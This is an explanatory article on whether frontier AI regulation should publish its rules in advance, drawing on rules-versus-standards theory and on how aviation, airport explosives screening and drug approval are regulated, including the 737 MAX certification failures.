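# Clear-rule regulation for frontier AI: lessons from aviation, medicine and finance

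## What does clear-rule regulation mean, and why is it proposed for frontier AI?

Under clear-rule regulation, the regulator publishes the duties, pass conditions and procedure before judging anyone by them, though it may keep some details of the tests confidential. Aviation authorities, drug regulators and bank supervisors broadly work this way. The United States has so far taken a different approach to the most capable AI models. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump issued in June 2026, led to a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to new models before release. CBS News reported on 10 September that the White House had finalised the framework in August but still had not published it. After the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the text, the administration declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses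 to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* criticised the secrecy by comparing it with the regulation of medicines and cars, which does not rely on secret approval methods or safety tests.

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, so a model that counted as one two years ago may not count today. Regulators worry about them partly because even the developer does not know in advance everything a new model can do. Dangerous-capability evaluations test for the most harmful abilities. Testers give the model tasks that resemble seriously harmful work, such as breaking into a computer network or planning the production of a weapon, and measure how far it gets or how much it helps a person get there. The results are evidence of what the model can do, but finding out whether the developer's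 safeguards would stop a determined user requires separate tests.

### Rules, standards and discretion

Speed limits can illustrate the difference between rules, standards and case-by-case discretion. "No faster than 50 kilometres an hour" is a rule. Lawmakers decide in advance exactly what they require, so the driver, the police and the judge only have to read a number. "Drive reasonably" is a standard. It states an aim and leaves someone, usually a judge after a crash, to decide what that aim required in the weather and traffic at the time. Under case-by-case discretion, the road would have no posted law, and an officer at the entrance would let some cars through and hold others back. Drivers would find out whether they could pass only when they arrived, and the officer would not have to treat the next driver the same way.

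*Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) describes how, in the summer of 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to make the AI company Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, while the White House reportedly pressed its rival OpenAI to limit a release. Both restrictions ended within weeks through informal negotiation. Ramzanali and Lenhart call this "presidential regulation", a term from the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who consider it less transparent, accountable and stable than statutes or ordinary agency rules.

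Vagueness and secrecy are separate problems, although people arguing about frontier AI often confuse them. If the police set a speed limit of 50 but put up no sign, the limit would still be a precise rule, but it would be useless to drivers. The trigger in Executive Order 14409 is similar, because a "covered frontier model" is one whose cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold. The threshold may be very exact, but a developer who has never seen it cannot plan around it. Conversely, a standard as loose as "drive reasonably" can be published in law. Clear-rule regulation can therefore include some standards, provided that the regulator publishes them and explains how it applies them in enough detail for a firm to predict the outcome.

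### What precision costs

Colin Diver's *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* (1983) uses airline pilots to examine how precise rules should be. Suppose a policymaker wants pilots to retire once the expected cost of the accidents they cause exceeds the cost of replacing them. Diver offers three ways to word the rule. The first bars anyone from flying a commercial aircraft after turning sixty. The second bars anyone who poses "an unreasonable risk of an accident". The third uses long tables to disqualify pilots with particular combinations of age, experience, blood pressure, eyesight and other measurements.

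He judges the wordings on three qualities. A rule is transparent if its words mean the same thing to everybody, accessible if people can apply it without much effort, and congruent if it produces the results the policymaker wanted. The birthday rule is transparent and accessible, but it grounds many healthy pilots. "Unreasonable risk" seems congruent, but two examiners may read it quite differently. The tables may sort pilots accurately, but they take a lot of effort to apply. Adding exemptions to the birthday rule does not help much. An exemption for "reasonably healthy" sixty-year-olds makes the rule vague again, and an exemption for anyone who can press 150 pounds and run five miles in 40 minutes is clear but measures the wrong thing.

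Diver proposes comparing the total cost to society of each wording. Precise wording tends to raise compliance and make enforcement cheaper, because people have less to dispute. It also costs more to write, since the drafters must know its likely effects and agree on where to draw the line, and it gives bad results wherever they draw the line in the wrong place. Diver thought the case for the age-60 rule, as it stood when he wrote, was closely balanced. Training a replacement pilot cost an estimated $250,000. But between 500 and 1,000 airline pilots turned sixty every year, individual hearings would have been expensive, and nobody had found a better predictor than age for some of the mental functions that matter most in a cockpit.

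In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the economist and lawyer Louis Kaplow distinguishes rules from standards by when their content is decided. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, while a court or agency decides what a standard requires afterwards. Kaplow treats detail as a separate matter, since a rule can be as simple as an age limit or as intricate as Diver's tables. Lawmakers work out a rule's content once, but the people subject to a standard and the officials who apply it have to work out what it requires each time.

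The trade-off fits in one line. Let a rule cost R to write and a standard cost S, and let each application cost r under the rule and s under the standard, counting the firm's legal advice as well as the regulator's time. Over n cases the rule is cheaper when

n × (s − r) > R − S

For example, a hypothetical rule that costs $10 million more to write but saves $100,000 per case pays for itself after 100 cases. The cases also have to be similar, because a rule may give the wrong result in any case its drafters didn't foresee, and this calculation leaves out those errors. Speed limits meet both conditions because they apply to millions of very similar journeys.

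Frontier AI does badly on both, because there are only a handful of major releases a year and each new model can do things the previous one could not. At ten reviews a year, the invented rule above would take a decade to break even, and by then the technology it described would no longer exist. Diver's article also supports this side. He observes that agencies write vaguer standards for granting licences than for prohibiting conduct, and he defends the practice because licensing cases are rare and complicated and the criteria mainly guide the official who decides. His example is the Comptroller of the Currency, the federal officer who charters national banks. In the 1970s the Comptroller received about 120 formal applications a year and for a long time judged them against five published factors, such as "earning prospects" and the "convenience and needs of the community", with no indication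 of their relative weight. Diver found this vagueness rational at 120 cases a year, so it ought to be more rational at ten.

### Why predictability may matter even with few cases

Others criticised the vague standards for granting bank charters. A Senate committee study complained in 1980 that these standards had exposed the process to charges of favouritism and arbitrary decisions, and noted that reviewers inside the Comptroller's office often disagreed with one another. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, has generally favoured precise published policies and has recommended them to the banking agencies and the securities regulator, among others. According to figures in Diver's notes, the Comptroller approved 18% of charter applications in 1965, 66% in 1973, 45% in 1977 and 88% in 1980. Diver takes such swings as a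 sign that economic conditions change and that the Comptroller needs room to respond, but an applicant could reasonably conclude that approval depended on the year.

Counting only the reviews also understates n in the inequality, which should include everyone who has to work out what the law will require. For a frontier model, that group is larger than the developers who reach the end of the process. A company commits money to a training run long before it has a model to submit. De Mooy (2026) argues in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that a developer should be able to predict, before the run is complete, whether the government will review the result. She also points to customers such as universities, health systems and banks, which build on these models and found out without warning that a supplier could disappear when Anthropic's went offline for nineteen days. The stakes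 per case are also high, which raises s, so a few cases can justify as much drafting as many lower-stakes ones would.

Part of Diver's defence does not apply to AI models. He could set compliance aside because, in his view, charter criteria exist to select applicants and nobody expects them to change how a bank behaves. A pass condition for AI models would exist largely to change behaviour. A developer who knows which safeguards will count can build them instead of guessing. By Diver's own reasoning, transparent wording is worth its drawbacks in this case.

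So the economics count against writing detailed technical requirements for models that nobody has yet seen. Publishing who must undergo review, how long it lasts and what reviewers look for takes little work, so the economics hardly count against that.

### Five layers of openness

Asking whether a regime is "open" or "secret" is too coarse for this purpose. A testing regime has five layers, and a regulator can publish some of them and withhold others. A driving test has all five:

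| Layer | In a driving test | In a review of a frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Anyone who wants to drive a car on public roads | For example, models above a set level of capability or computing power |
| What the applicant must show | Safe control of the car and knowledge of traffic law | For example, that the model gives an attacker no serious help, or that its safeguards hold |
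| Which methods of showing it the regulator accepts | A theory paper and a drive with an examiner | For example, a set evaluation protocol run by the developer, an auditor or the government |
| The exact test items | This morning's questions and route | The particular network to break into or problem to solve |
| The results and reasons | A pass or fail and a list of faults, for the candidate | A decision about release and the evidence behind it |

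Clear-rule regulation asks for openness in advance about the top three layers: what the rules cover, what an applicant must show and which methods are accepted. Whether the other two should be public is open to argument. The driving test is open in this sense. Its top three layers are public, which is enough for a learner to prepare, although candidates do not see the route beforehand and other people never see their list of faults. Governments have serious reasons for keeping some layers secret, including national security.

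De Mooy points out that national security regulators have already split the layers in export control. For decades the US government published thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key or the performance of hardware, so that companies could work out their own obligations, but kept its assessment methods classified. She suggests the same for AI, with a public screen that tells developers whether the government will review them and classified tests behind it. The obvious candidate for a screen is the amount of computing used in training. An earlier federal threshold was 10²⁶ operations, and the EU's AI Act uses 10²⁵. A developer can know the figure before training starts, but it is a rough proxy for danger. Developers can structure a training run to stay below the line, more efficient algorithms get the same capability from less computing, and further training that uses little computing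 can add capabilities without crossing it. Diver's birthday rule has the same faults, and because of them De Mooy would use the number only to decide which models get a closer look.

*The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, in Homeland Security Newswire, makes a similar division. It accepts that the government should hide anything that would help someone mount an AI-powered cyberattack, but says that publishing the definition of a covered model or the evaluation criteria poses no such danger. Procedure applies to all five layers, and De Mooy asks for more of it than most critics do. She wants a maximum review period with release as the default when time runs out, written reasons for each decision, and an appeal to a different government authority.

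### Principles first, rules later

Calls for published rules come from several sources. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called for binding regulation like that of cars, aeroplanes and drugs, modelled on agencies such as the Federal Aviation Administration, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Of course the government should regulate AI* (2026). Homeland Security Newswire argues that published rules matter for trust, because when outsiders can't see the criteria, people can attribute either an approval or a refusal to political favour. Stan (2026) raises the issue of competition in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, pointing out that only the big companies have read the rules and that the preview largely left out open-source developers.

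Some people oppose the comparison with aircraft. Sam Altman of OpenAI has argued for a "lighter touch", saying the world should accept some bad outcomes in return for the technology's benefits. The Los Angeles Times columnist distrusts both camps and suspects that AI companies welcome regulation as long as they get to design it. Publishing the rules would not alone settle that worry, since companies could lobby for weak rules just as easily, but outsiders would at least be able to see that the rules were weak.

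After making the comparison with medicines and cars, Semafor's columnist doubted that the government was hiding much. In the columnist's view, AI in 2026 resembles aviation in the 1920s, when planes existed but killed people, and it took decades of research and regulation to make them safe. If the science of testing AI is that young, there may be few good rules to publish.

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest answer to this difficulty, and it predates the executive order. Schuett and colleagues start from the same immaturity and ask which kind of requirement should come first. A "principle", roughly what lawyers call a standard, might say that frontier AI systems should be safe and secure. A "rule" might require developers to evaluate models for dangerous capabilities by following a named protocol. Rules give developers certainty and are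 easier to enforce, but they go out of date quickly and encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt better, and they suit a regulator that does not yet know which behaviour would serve its purpose. Schuett and colleagues recommend starting mostly with principles, although they think some requirements could already be rules. They also recommend that regulators and third parties closely monitor how developers comply, and that governments urgently build up regulators' capacity. They think the regime should probably become more rule-based over time, with each requirement moving at its own pace.

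The chapter's argument for this order assumes that the risks are poorly understood and change fast, that safety practices are immature, and that developers are best placed to improve those practices, although their incentives differ from the public's. It also assumes that regulators lack expertise and information and are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed requirements, and that frontier developers can cope with the uncertainty. The chapter acknowledges that anyone who rejects these assumptions may have reason to prefer more rules from the start.

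The last of these assumptions looks the most fragile. A company with a large legal department can work under a principle like "safe and secure" for a few years, but a small open-source group may not manage it. The assumption about incentives also matters, because a principle leaves the developer to decide what safety requires. If the developer would rather ship, the principle is only as effective as the scrutiny behind it. Close oversight therefore makes the early phase tolerable, and a government that adopted loose principles without inspectors would get the drawbacks of both approaches.

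The case for principles also concerns how precise requirements should be, and it doesn't justify keeping the principles unpublished. A regulator that accepted all seven assumptions could still announce now which models it will review and require their developers to show that the models give no serious help to cyberattackers. It could let each developer propose its own evidence at first, then replace those proposals with a fixed protocol once testers agree on one that works.

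## How is an aircraft approved before it carries passengers?

Before airlines can carry passengers in a new aircraft model, its manufacturer needs a type certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator. The certificate records the FAA's finding that the design meets published safety standards. For airliners, these standards are in Part 25 of the aviation regulations, which covers everything from brakes and doors to stall warnings. Anyone can read them in *Airworthiness Standards* on the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, so a manufacturer can study them years before it has a design to submit.

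### From application to certificate

Suppose a manufacturer wants to certify an airliner in which computers, rather than cables, carry the pilot's commands to the wings and tail. It first applies to the FAA. The regulations in force on the application date generally apply throughout the project, even if the FAA later amends them. However, an application for an airliner lasts five years, and a manufacturer that needs longer may have to meet some newer rules.

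The FAA and the manufacturer then draw up the certification basis, a list of every requirement the design must meet. Most of these come from Part 25, but its drafters could not foresee every invention. Where a design has a novel or unusual feature, the FAA can write a special condition, which the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) describes as a rule of particular applicability. It is as binding on that design as Part 25 is on every airliner. The FAA publishes special conditions in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and normally invites comments, so competitors, pilots' unions and the public can see what the agency requires and object.

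The manufacturer must also decide how to prove that it meets each requirement. The FAA publishes methods it accepts, called means of compliance, in advisory circulars. The circular on system failures, the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), offers "acceptable means, but not the only means" of satisfying the regulation, so a manufacturer may propose another method. The FAA may also ask for more evidence if it learns that following the circular would not satisfy the regulation in a particular case. The circular advises manufacturers to get the FAA's agreement early, since a long test programme is wasted if the FAA then rejects the method.

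Much of this negotiation is private. When the FAA and the manufacturer need to settle a difficult point, such as whether a new kind of analysis is good enough, they record their positions in an issue paper. The FAA mostly keeps issue papers confidential, along with the manufacturer's drawings and test data, because they would show competitors how the aircraft works. Competitors can read that the new airliner must survive a certain failure, but not the analysis that persuaded the FAA that it does.

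The manufacturer then produces the evidence. In *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, Alp calls testing the centrepiece of this stage, but notes that manufacturers can also rely on analysis, inspection, the architecture of a system or earlier findings of compliance. The choice depends on the hazard. For example, flutter is a vibration that can tear a wing apart. To show that a wing will not flutter, a manufacturer may combine calculations with wind-tunnel tests, ground vibration tests and test flights. The manufacturer runs most of these tests itself, while the FAA reviews the results, watches some of the tests and sends its own pilots on certification flights.

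If the FAA accepts the evidence, it issues the type certificate. The certificate covers only the design, and the FAA separately approves the factory and each aircraft that leaves it. Oversight continues as long as the model flies. The manufacturer must write maintenance instructions, including any inspections its safety analysis depends on. If a dangerous defect turns up in service, the FAA can issue an airworthiness directive, a public and legally binding order to inspect or repair the aircraft, or to stop flying it.

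### How a special condition becomes a general rule

Part 25 did not adequately cover electronic flight controls when they were new. For years the FAA handled them through special conditions and findings that an unconventional design was as safe as one that followed the rule. In August 2024 it rewrote several parts of the general rules to cover the technology. The FAA expects the new text to reduce the number of special conditions and issue papers, which makes certification more predictable for the next applicant. Schuett and colleagues recommended that AI regulation similarly move from broad requirements to more specific ones.

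The FAA began assigning these questions to advisory groups in 1992 and did not adopt a rule until August 2024. The groups disagreed about how to treat latent failures (failures that nobody notices when they happen), so in 2006 the FAA asked for a single set of criteria. It received one in 2010 and proposed a rule in December 2022. The European regulator had already put much of the same material into its own standards in 2003 and 2005, and it added the common criteria in January 2020.

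The delay mattered for safety. In 2024 the FAA acknowledged that its existing regulations did not prevent it from certifying an aircraft in which a hidden failure, combined with one other failure, could cause a catastrophic accident. The FAA can write special conditions for one new design at a time, but these don't fix a general rule that is too weak for all designs.

Almost all the manufacturers and other organisations that commented wanted the American text to match the European one more closely, and looser rules were not their main request. A company that sells in both markets has to satisfy both regulators, so each difference can mean proving the same thing twice.

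### How rare must a failure be?

The best-known requirement in the 2024 revision is section 25.1309 of the regulations, which applies to most of the equipment on an airliner. Under this section, the worse the effect of a failure, the rarer the failure must be. The FAA's circular sorts failures into four classes by severity, plus a fifth for failures that have no effect on safety, with no limit on how often those may happen.

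| Severity | Typical effect | How rare it must be | Average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins or a little more work for the crew | May be "probable" | About 1 in 1,000 or less |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | "Remote" | About 1 in 100,000 or less |
| Hazardous | Death or serious injury of a small number of people other than the crew, or a crew too overloaded to rely on | "Extremely remote" | About 1 in 10 million or less |
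| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | "Extremely improbable" | About 1 in a billion or less |

The International Federation of Airworthiness explains the last figure. The aim is for an aircraft's systems together to cause less than one accident in 10 million flight hours, or 10⁻⁷ per hour. If a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, each is allowed a hundredth of that rate, or 10⁻⁹ per hour.

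Manufacturers cannot confirm a failure rate this low by flying, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each flew 3,000 hours a year would need more than 300 years to reach a billion hours. Engineers instead measure how often individual components fail and calculate how often dangerous combinations of failures can be expected to occur.

Imagine that two computer channels can each control the aircraft, that each fails once in 100,000 flight hours, and that losing both would be catastrophic. If the failures are independent, the probability of losing both in the same hour is

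10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰

That is one in 10 billion, which passes with a factor of ten to spare. Now suppose that 1% of failures have a cause that knocks out both channels, such as a flooded equipment bay or an error in software that they share. The probability becomes roughly

0.01 × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻⁷

or one in 10 million, a hundred times above the target. Each channel is exactly as reliable as before. For the design to meet the target, no more than about one failure in 10,000 could affect both channels, and engineers would struggle to measure a share that small.

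For this reason the FAA does not rely on the multiplication alone. Section 25.1309 also forbids any catastrophic condition caused by a single failure. In the circular, the FAA tells manufacturers to assume that single failures will happen, however improbable they look, and recommends keeping components apart so that a failure can't spread between them. If the shared cause in the example is a single failure, the design would break this rule even if the calculated probability of catastrophe were very low.

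Hidden failures also raise the risk. Suppose the second channel is a backup that can fail without anyone noticing, and mechanics check it every 1,000 flight hours. The chance that it has already failed at any given moment is, on average, 10⁻⁵ × 1,000 ÷ 2, or 0.005. The chance of the main channel failing while the backup is out is then 0.005 × 10⁻⁵, or 5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, which is fifty times the target. Checking the backup every 20 hours would reduce this to the target of 10⁻⁹.

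The 2024 rule covers cases where two failures could together be catastrophic and one of them could stay hidden for more than one flight. The manufacturer must show that adding further protection is impractical. The hidden failures may have a combined probability of no more than 1 in 1,000, and once a hidden failure has occurred, the remaining chance of catastrophe must still be "remote". The manufacturer must also include any inspections needed to meet these limits in the aircraft's mandatory maintenance instructions.

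### Numbers that guide judgement

Section 25.1309 requires a catastrophic failure condition to be "extremely improbable", which the regulations define as not expected to occur during the whole operating life of all aircraft of that type. The one-in-a-billion figure comes from the circular, not the regulation, and the circular has no legal force. The FAA first attached probabilities to the legal terms in 1982, when aircraft systems had become too complicated to check one fault at a time. It meant the numbers to supplement engineering judgement, and it still counts a design that meets them as having "some, but not necessarily sufficient, evidence" of compliance.

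In the terms used earlier for speed limits, "extremely improbable" works like a standard, and the FAA explains in the circular how it applies that standard. A manufacturer can therefore predict most of the outcome, but the FAA can still reject a calculation built on poor assumptions. In the circular, the FAA asks applicants to justify their assumptions, data sources and methods, because a very low calculated probability may only reflect optimistic assumptions.

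The FAA also does not use probabilities where nobody can estimate them. For emergency evacuation equipment, for example, it requires particular design features or reliability demonstrations, because so many different events can lead to an evacuation that the agency could not define suitable scenarios.

Software creates a similar difficulty. Engineers can measure how fast a pump wears out, but a mistake in a program is there from the first flight and causes trouble only under certain conditions. In 1998 an advisory group warned that methods designed for simpler systems might not adequately cover highly integrated electronics. Regulators and manufacturers have since added "development assurance", which means checking how a company sets its requirements, writes the software and verifies the result. These checks increase confidence that the company has found its mistakes, but they can't show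 that none are left.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. In October 2018 a Lion Air MAX crashed 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. Less than five months later an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 (JURIST, *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe*, 2020).

Both flights involved the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. In each accident, that sensor gave a false reading and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it. Boeing had left a description of MCAS out of the pilots' manual, so the Lion Air crew had little chance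 of knowing what was pushing the nose down.

The ban on catastrophic single failures did not stop this design because Boeing had rated an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", not catastrophic. Boeing assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct the problem. House investigators later found that one of Boeing's test pilots had needed more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had called the result catastrophic. Boeing did not give the FAA this information. It also made MCAS more powerful during development, and important FAA staff did not learn about the change.

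Two features of the certification system made these mistakes harder to catch. The first was delegation. The FAA does not have enough engineers to check every part of an airliner, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to decide on its behalf whether the design meets its rules. These employees know the aircraft well, but the company they are checking pays their salaries and controls their careers. This conflict of interest, which the House committee called "conflicted representation", was one of the five main factors in its final report.

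The changed-product rule also helped Boeing. A manufacturer that modifies a certified aircraft can apply to amend the old certificate instead of starting again. Parts affected by a significant change generally have to meet current standards unless that would be impractical, and unchanged parts can keep to the older ones. The MAX was the 12th derivative of the 737, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020), and the original dated from the 1960s. The MAX kept an older arrangement of cockpit warnings that a new airliner could not have used. Boeing also wanted airlines to be able to move their 737 pilots to the MAX without simulator training, which gave it a reason to play down anything new.

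The changed-product rule worked as written, so the weakness was in the rule itself. Delegation was also lawful, although closer supervision could have reduced the damage. Withholding the simulator result was a failure of conduct that better wording in section 25.1309 would not have fixed. In the treatment of pilots, both guidance and conduct were at fault. FAA guidance allowed manufacturers to assume that crews would react correctly within a few seconds, and Boeing kept that assumption after it had evidence against it.

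The House committee's report, written by its majority staff, blamed both Boeing and the FAA. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) described faulty technical assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of transparency by its managers and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". Business Jet Traveler reported that the committee also found the FAA had missed chances to change the direction of the aircraft's development. Published rules could not make up for the FAA applying them to incomplete facts, but they did help afterwards, because anyone who knew the severity classes could see exactly where the safety analysis had gone wrong.

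Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The law requires the FAA to approve each company employee who acts on the agency's behalf, and it protects those employees from interference by their managers. It also requires the agency to make applicants clearly document technical details, failure modes and pilots' response times. The FAA did not add this requirement to its circular until August 2024. The revised section 25.1309 took effect the following month, although most of its content came from the older work on hidden failures.

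Congress has already relaxed one part of the law, which would have barred the FAA from certifying airliners without a modern crew-alerting system after December 2022. Two further versions of the MAX were going to miss that date, so Congress exempted them on condition that Boeing made other safety improvements. The published deadline did not prevent the exemption, but it meant lawmakers had to grant it openly, on terms that outsiders could read.

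### What accident rates can show

Flying is still very safe. The International Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body, counted seven fatal accidents in about 40.6 million flights in 2024, or roughly one in every 5.8 million, up from one fatal accident in 2023. Accidents are so rare that a few more can multiply the annual rate. The certification rules hardly changed between those years, so the increase is almost no evidence of how well they work.

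Even the long-term improvement doesn't have a single cause. Airlines train pilots in simulators, controllers keep aircraft apart, mechanics inspect them, and investigators publish what they learn from each crash. Certification supports some of this work, for instance by setting inspection intervals, but the accident rate reflects all of it. There is also no comparison group of uncertified airliners carrying millions of passengers. Many of the aircraft flying today were certified under older versions of the rules, so a recent safety record partly reflects standards that the FAA has since replaced.

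### A certification test with secret pass marks

Regulators can publish safety targets for aircraft without making an engine more likely to fail. But a bomber who knew the smallest charge that a baggage scanner had to detect could pack a slightly smaller one. When the FAA began certifying explosives detectors, it therefore had to give manufacturers the detection requirements while keeping them secret from the public.

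The programme grew out of the bombing of Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, in December 1988. The following year Congress told the FAA to require detectors at least as good as those based on thermal neutron analysis, a technique then available. A presidential commission criticised the technique's detection ability and false alarms in 1990, and scientific advisers recommended standards that covered substantially smaller amounts of explosive. The FAA's *Explosive Detection Systems; Proposed Criteria for Certification* (1992) recounts that Congress then based the requirement on the threat instead of an existing technology. Under the new law, the FAA could not make airlines buy a detector until tests had shown that it could find the kinds and amounts of explosive likely to destroy an aircraft.

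The FAA issued its criteria for explosives detectors on 10 September 1993 and amended them in 1998. Both the 1992 proposal and the FAA's *Explosives Detection Systems* (1998) separate public from withheld information in the same way. The public text requires a detector to raise its first alarm automatically, without relying on an operator's skill. It must find explosives whatever their shape or position, must not endanger people or damage luggage, and must process at least 450 bags an hour. The FAA deleted the tables listing the types and quantities of explosive, the minimum detection rates and the maximum rate of false alarms. In 1998 it also withheld details of the objects used in the tests. A public report from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, had to give the required detection rate as "X1" and the false-alarm limit as "Y", leaving the 450 bags as the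 only actual number in its list.

A prospective manufacturer could ask for the complete criteria, including the secret sections, if it had the necessary security clearance and a genuine need for them. The National Academies' testing protocol assumed that the manufacturer would first test its own machine using, as far as possible, the same procedures and performance criteria as the FAA. The manufacturer had to submit those results before the FAA would let it ship the machine to the government's test centre in Atlantic City. The manufacturer also paid the direct costs of testing. The FAA expected access to the secret sections to cost small firms little, but a firm without cleared staff might have found the process harder than that estimate suggests.

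Secrecy did more harm to public scrutiny. The 1998 amendment added a second route to certification, which let a machine pass by finding detonators instead of the main explosive charge. The Air Line Pilots Association objected that detonators would be hard to spot in a cluttered bag and that the change would weaken the existing criteria. The FAA replied that its research had shown that detonators could be detected and that the new standard was no weaker than the old one. Readers could follow the argument but could not check the FAA's answer, because the detection rates for both routes were secret. The FAA also received five responses about the confidential sections, which led it to add one more detonator to the secret list. It placed its replies in a non-public file.

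Outsiders could still criticise the test without learning the pass marks. In 1994, *Aviation Security*, a report by the GAO, Congress's audit office, concluded that the FAA's certification process did not adequately test whether new detectors would perform well and reliably. The FAA opposed making airport trials part of certification because they would probably add time and cost. The dispute was about whether laboratory results would match performance in daily use, and the GAO could explain it publicly without revealing how much explosive a detector might miss.

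The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which took over airport security after the September 2001 attacks, now protects this kind of material under a general rule, *49 CFR 1520*. The rule covers "sensitive security information", a category separate from classified secrets. It includes the performance specifications of screening devices, descriptions of test objects and procedures, and test data from the equipment. People who need the information for approved security work can see it, though the TSA may require a background check first. Companies seeking certification can therefore receive it, but they must protect it.

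Read literally, the current rule covers more than the FAA chose to hide in the 1990s. In June 1993 the FAA invited public comment on a draft of its plan for certification testing. The current rule treats any description of a test procedure as sensitive unless the TSA decides otherwise in writing. The TSA can also release information that no longer meets the criteria for secrecy. It could therefore publish how a detector is tested while hiding what the detector might miss, but that decision is left to the TSA, which also runs the screening.

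## How is a drug or medical device approved before sale?

A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States designs most of the tests the drug must pass. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines and medical devices, publishes the standard of proof, comments on the company's plans and judges the results. The FDA does not need secret pass marks like those for baggage scanners, because knowing the trial design does not help a company make an ineffective drug work. Most of the information the FDA keeps confidential comes from the companies, and since 2025 the agency has gone back and forth over how much of it to release.

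### From the first volunteer to the pharmacy

The company starts with laboratory and animal tests. It then sends the FDA an investigational new drug application, which contains those results, details of how it makes the drug and a plan for the first human trial. The FDA has 30 days to object. If it doesn't, and an independent ethics board approves the plan, the trial can begin.

Phase 1 usually involves 20 to 100 people, often healthy volunteers, and shows how the body handles the drug and what dose people tolerate. In phase 2, up to several hundred patients take it, which gives the first real evidence of whether it works. Phase 3 compares the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients. The trials the company mainly relies on to prove that the drug works are called pivotal trials, and they are usually from phase 3.

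The company then applies for approval and must include full reports of its studies, including those that failed. The FDA first decides, within 60 days, whether the application is complete enough to review. In *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters* (2021), Chahal, Mukherjee and colleagues examined 103 refusals at this stage and classed 84.5% of the 644 reasons given as scientific deficiencies.

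Physicians, statisticians and chemists at the FDA review the evidence, and inspectors may visit the factory. A standard review takes 10 to 12 months, according to Psychiatric Times' *What the FDA's Reported Voucher Pause Could Mean for Psilocybin Reviews* (2026). The FDA has published target dates, but a drug isn't automatically approved if the agency misses one. De Mooy's proposal for AI would be stricter on the regulator, because a model could go on sale once the review period ran out.

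At the end, the FDA either approves the drug for particular uses or sends a "complete response letter", which lists the reasons for rejection. The company can fix the problems and apply again.

Monitoring continues after approval because even a large trial can miss a rare danger. If none of 3,000 patients suffers a particular side effect, the true rate could still be about 1 in 1,000, or 1,000 cases among a million users. Companies must report side effects they learn of, and the FDA can order new studies, require stronger warnings or withdraw its approval.

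### What the company has to prove

Since 1962, US law has required "substantial evidence" that a drug works. Mondaq's legal analysis *FDA Emphasizes Totality-of-the-evidence Approach In Revised “substantial Evidence” Draft Guidance* (2026) quotes the definition. The evidence must come from "adequate and well-controlled investigations" by qualified experts and must allow such experts to conclude fairly that the drug has the effect its label claims. The definition sets no number of patients and no minimum benefit, so it is a standard in the legal sense. FDA regulations describe a well-controlled trial, and guidance documents explain which results the agency accepts for particular diseases.

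A company that wants more certainty than guidance gives can ask the FDA for a special protocol assessment before it pays for a pivotal trial. A single pivotal trial can cost $30 million to $150 million, according to Prasad and Makary (2026), who then held senior posts at the FDA, in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*. The company sends the FDA the complete trial plan, including who will take part, what the comparison treatment will be, which outcome counts and how statisticians will analyse it. The FDA aims to respond within 45 days. If the two sides agree, they record the agreement in writing, so the company knows the full standard its trial must meet before it treats the first patient.

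The FDA can abandon the agreement if, after the trial has begun, it identifies a substantial scientific issue essential to judging the drug. Amarin, for example, had agreed a trial with the FDA to show that its fish-oil drug Vascepa lowered triglycerides, a type of fat in the blood, in patients already taking statins. The trial succeeded, but in October 2013 the FDA withdrew the agreement because large studies of other drugs had cast doubt on whether lowering triglycerides prevented heart attacks. Amarin then could not get the approval it wanted. The FDA's reason was good, since patients take such a drug to avoid heart attacks. A much larger trial later found that Vascepa did reduce them, and the FDA approved that use in 2019.

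Agreeing on a trial's design also doesn't settle how the FDA will interpret the data. Lykos Therapeutics had such an agreement, called a special protocol assessment, for its trials of MDMA-assisted therapy for post-traumatic stress disorder, but the FDA rejected the application in 2024 and asked for another trial. One difficulty was that many participants could tell whether they had taken MDMA, which may have influenced how they rated their symptoms. In a letter, *FDA Evaluation of MDMA AT for PTSD*, members of the House of Representatives asked the agency how it handles concerns that go beyond the endpoints and control conditions in a special protocol assessment.

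### Why two trials?

For decades the FDA generally interpreted substantial evidence as two successful trials. The reason is statistical. If a drug does nothing, the patients who take it may still do better than the others by luck. The usual threshold lets this happen in 2.5% of trials, or 1 in 40. A useless drug that has to pass two independent trials must be lucky twice:

0.025 × 0.025 = 0.000625

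That is 1 in 1,600.

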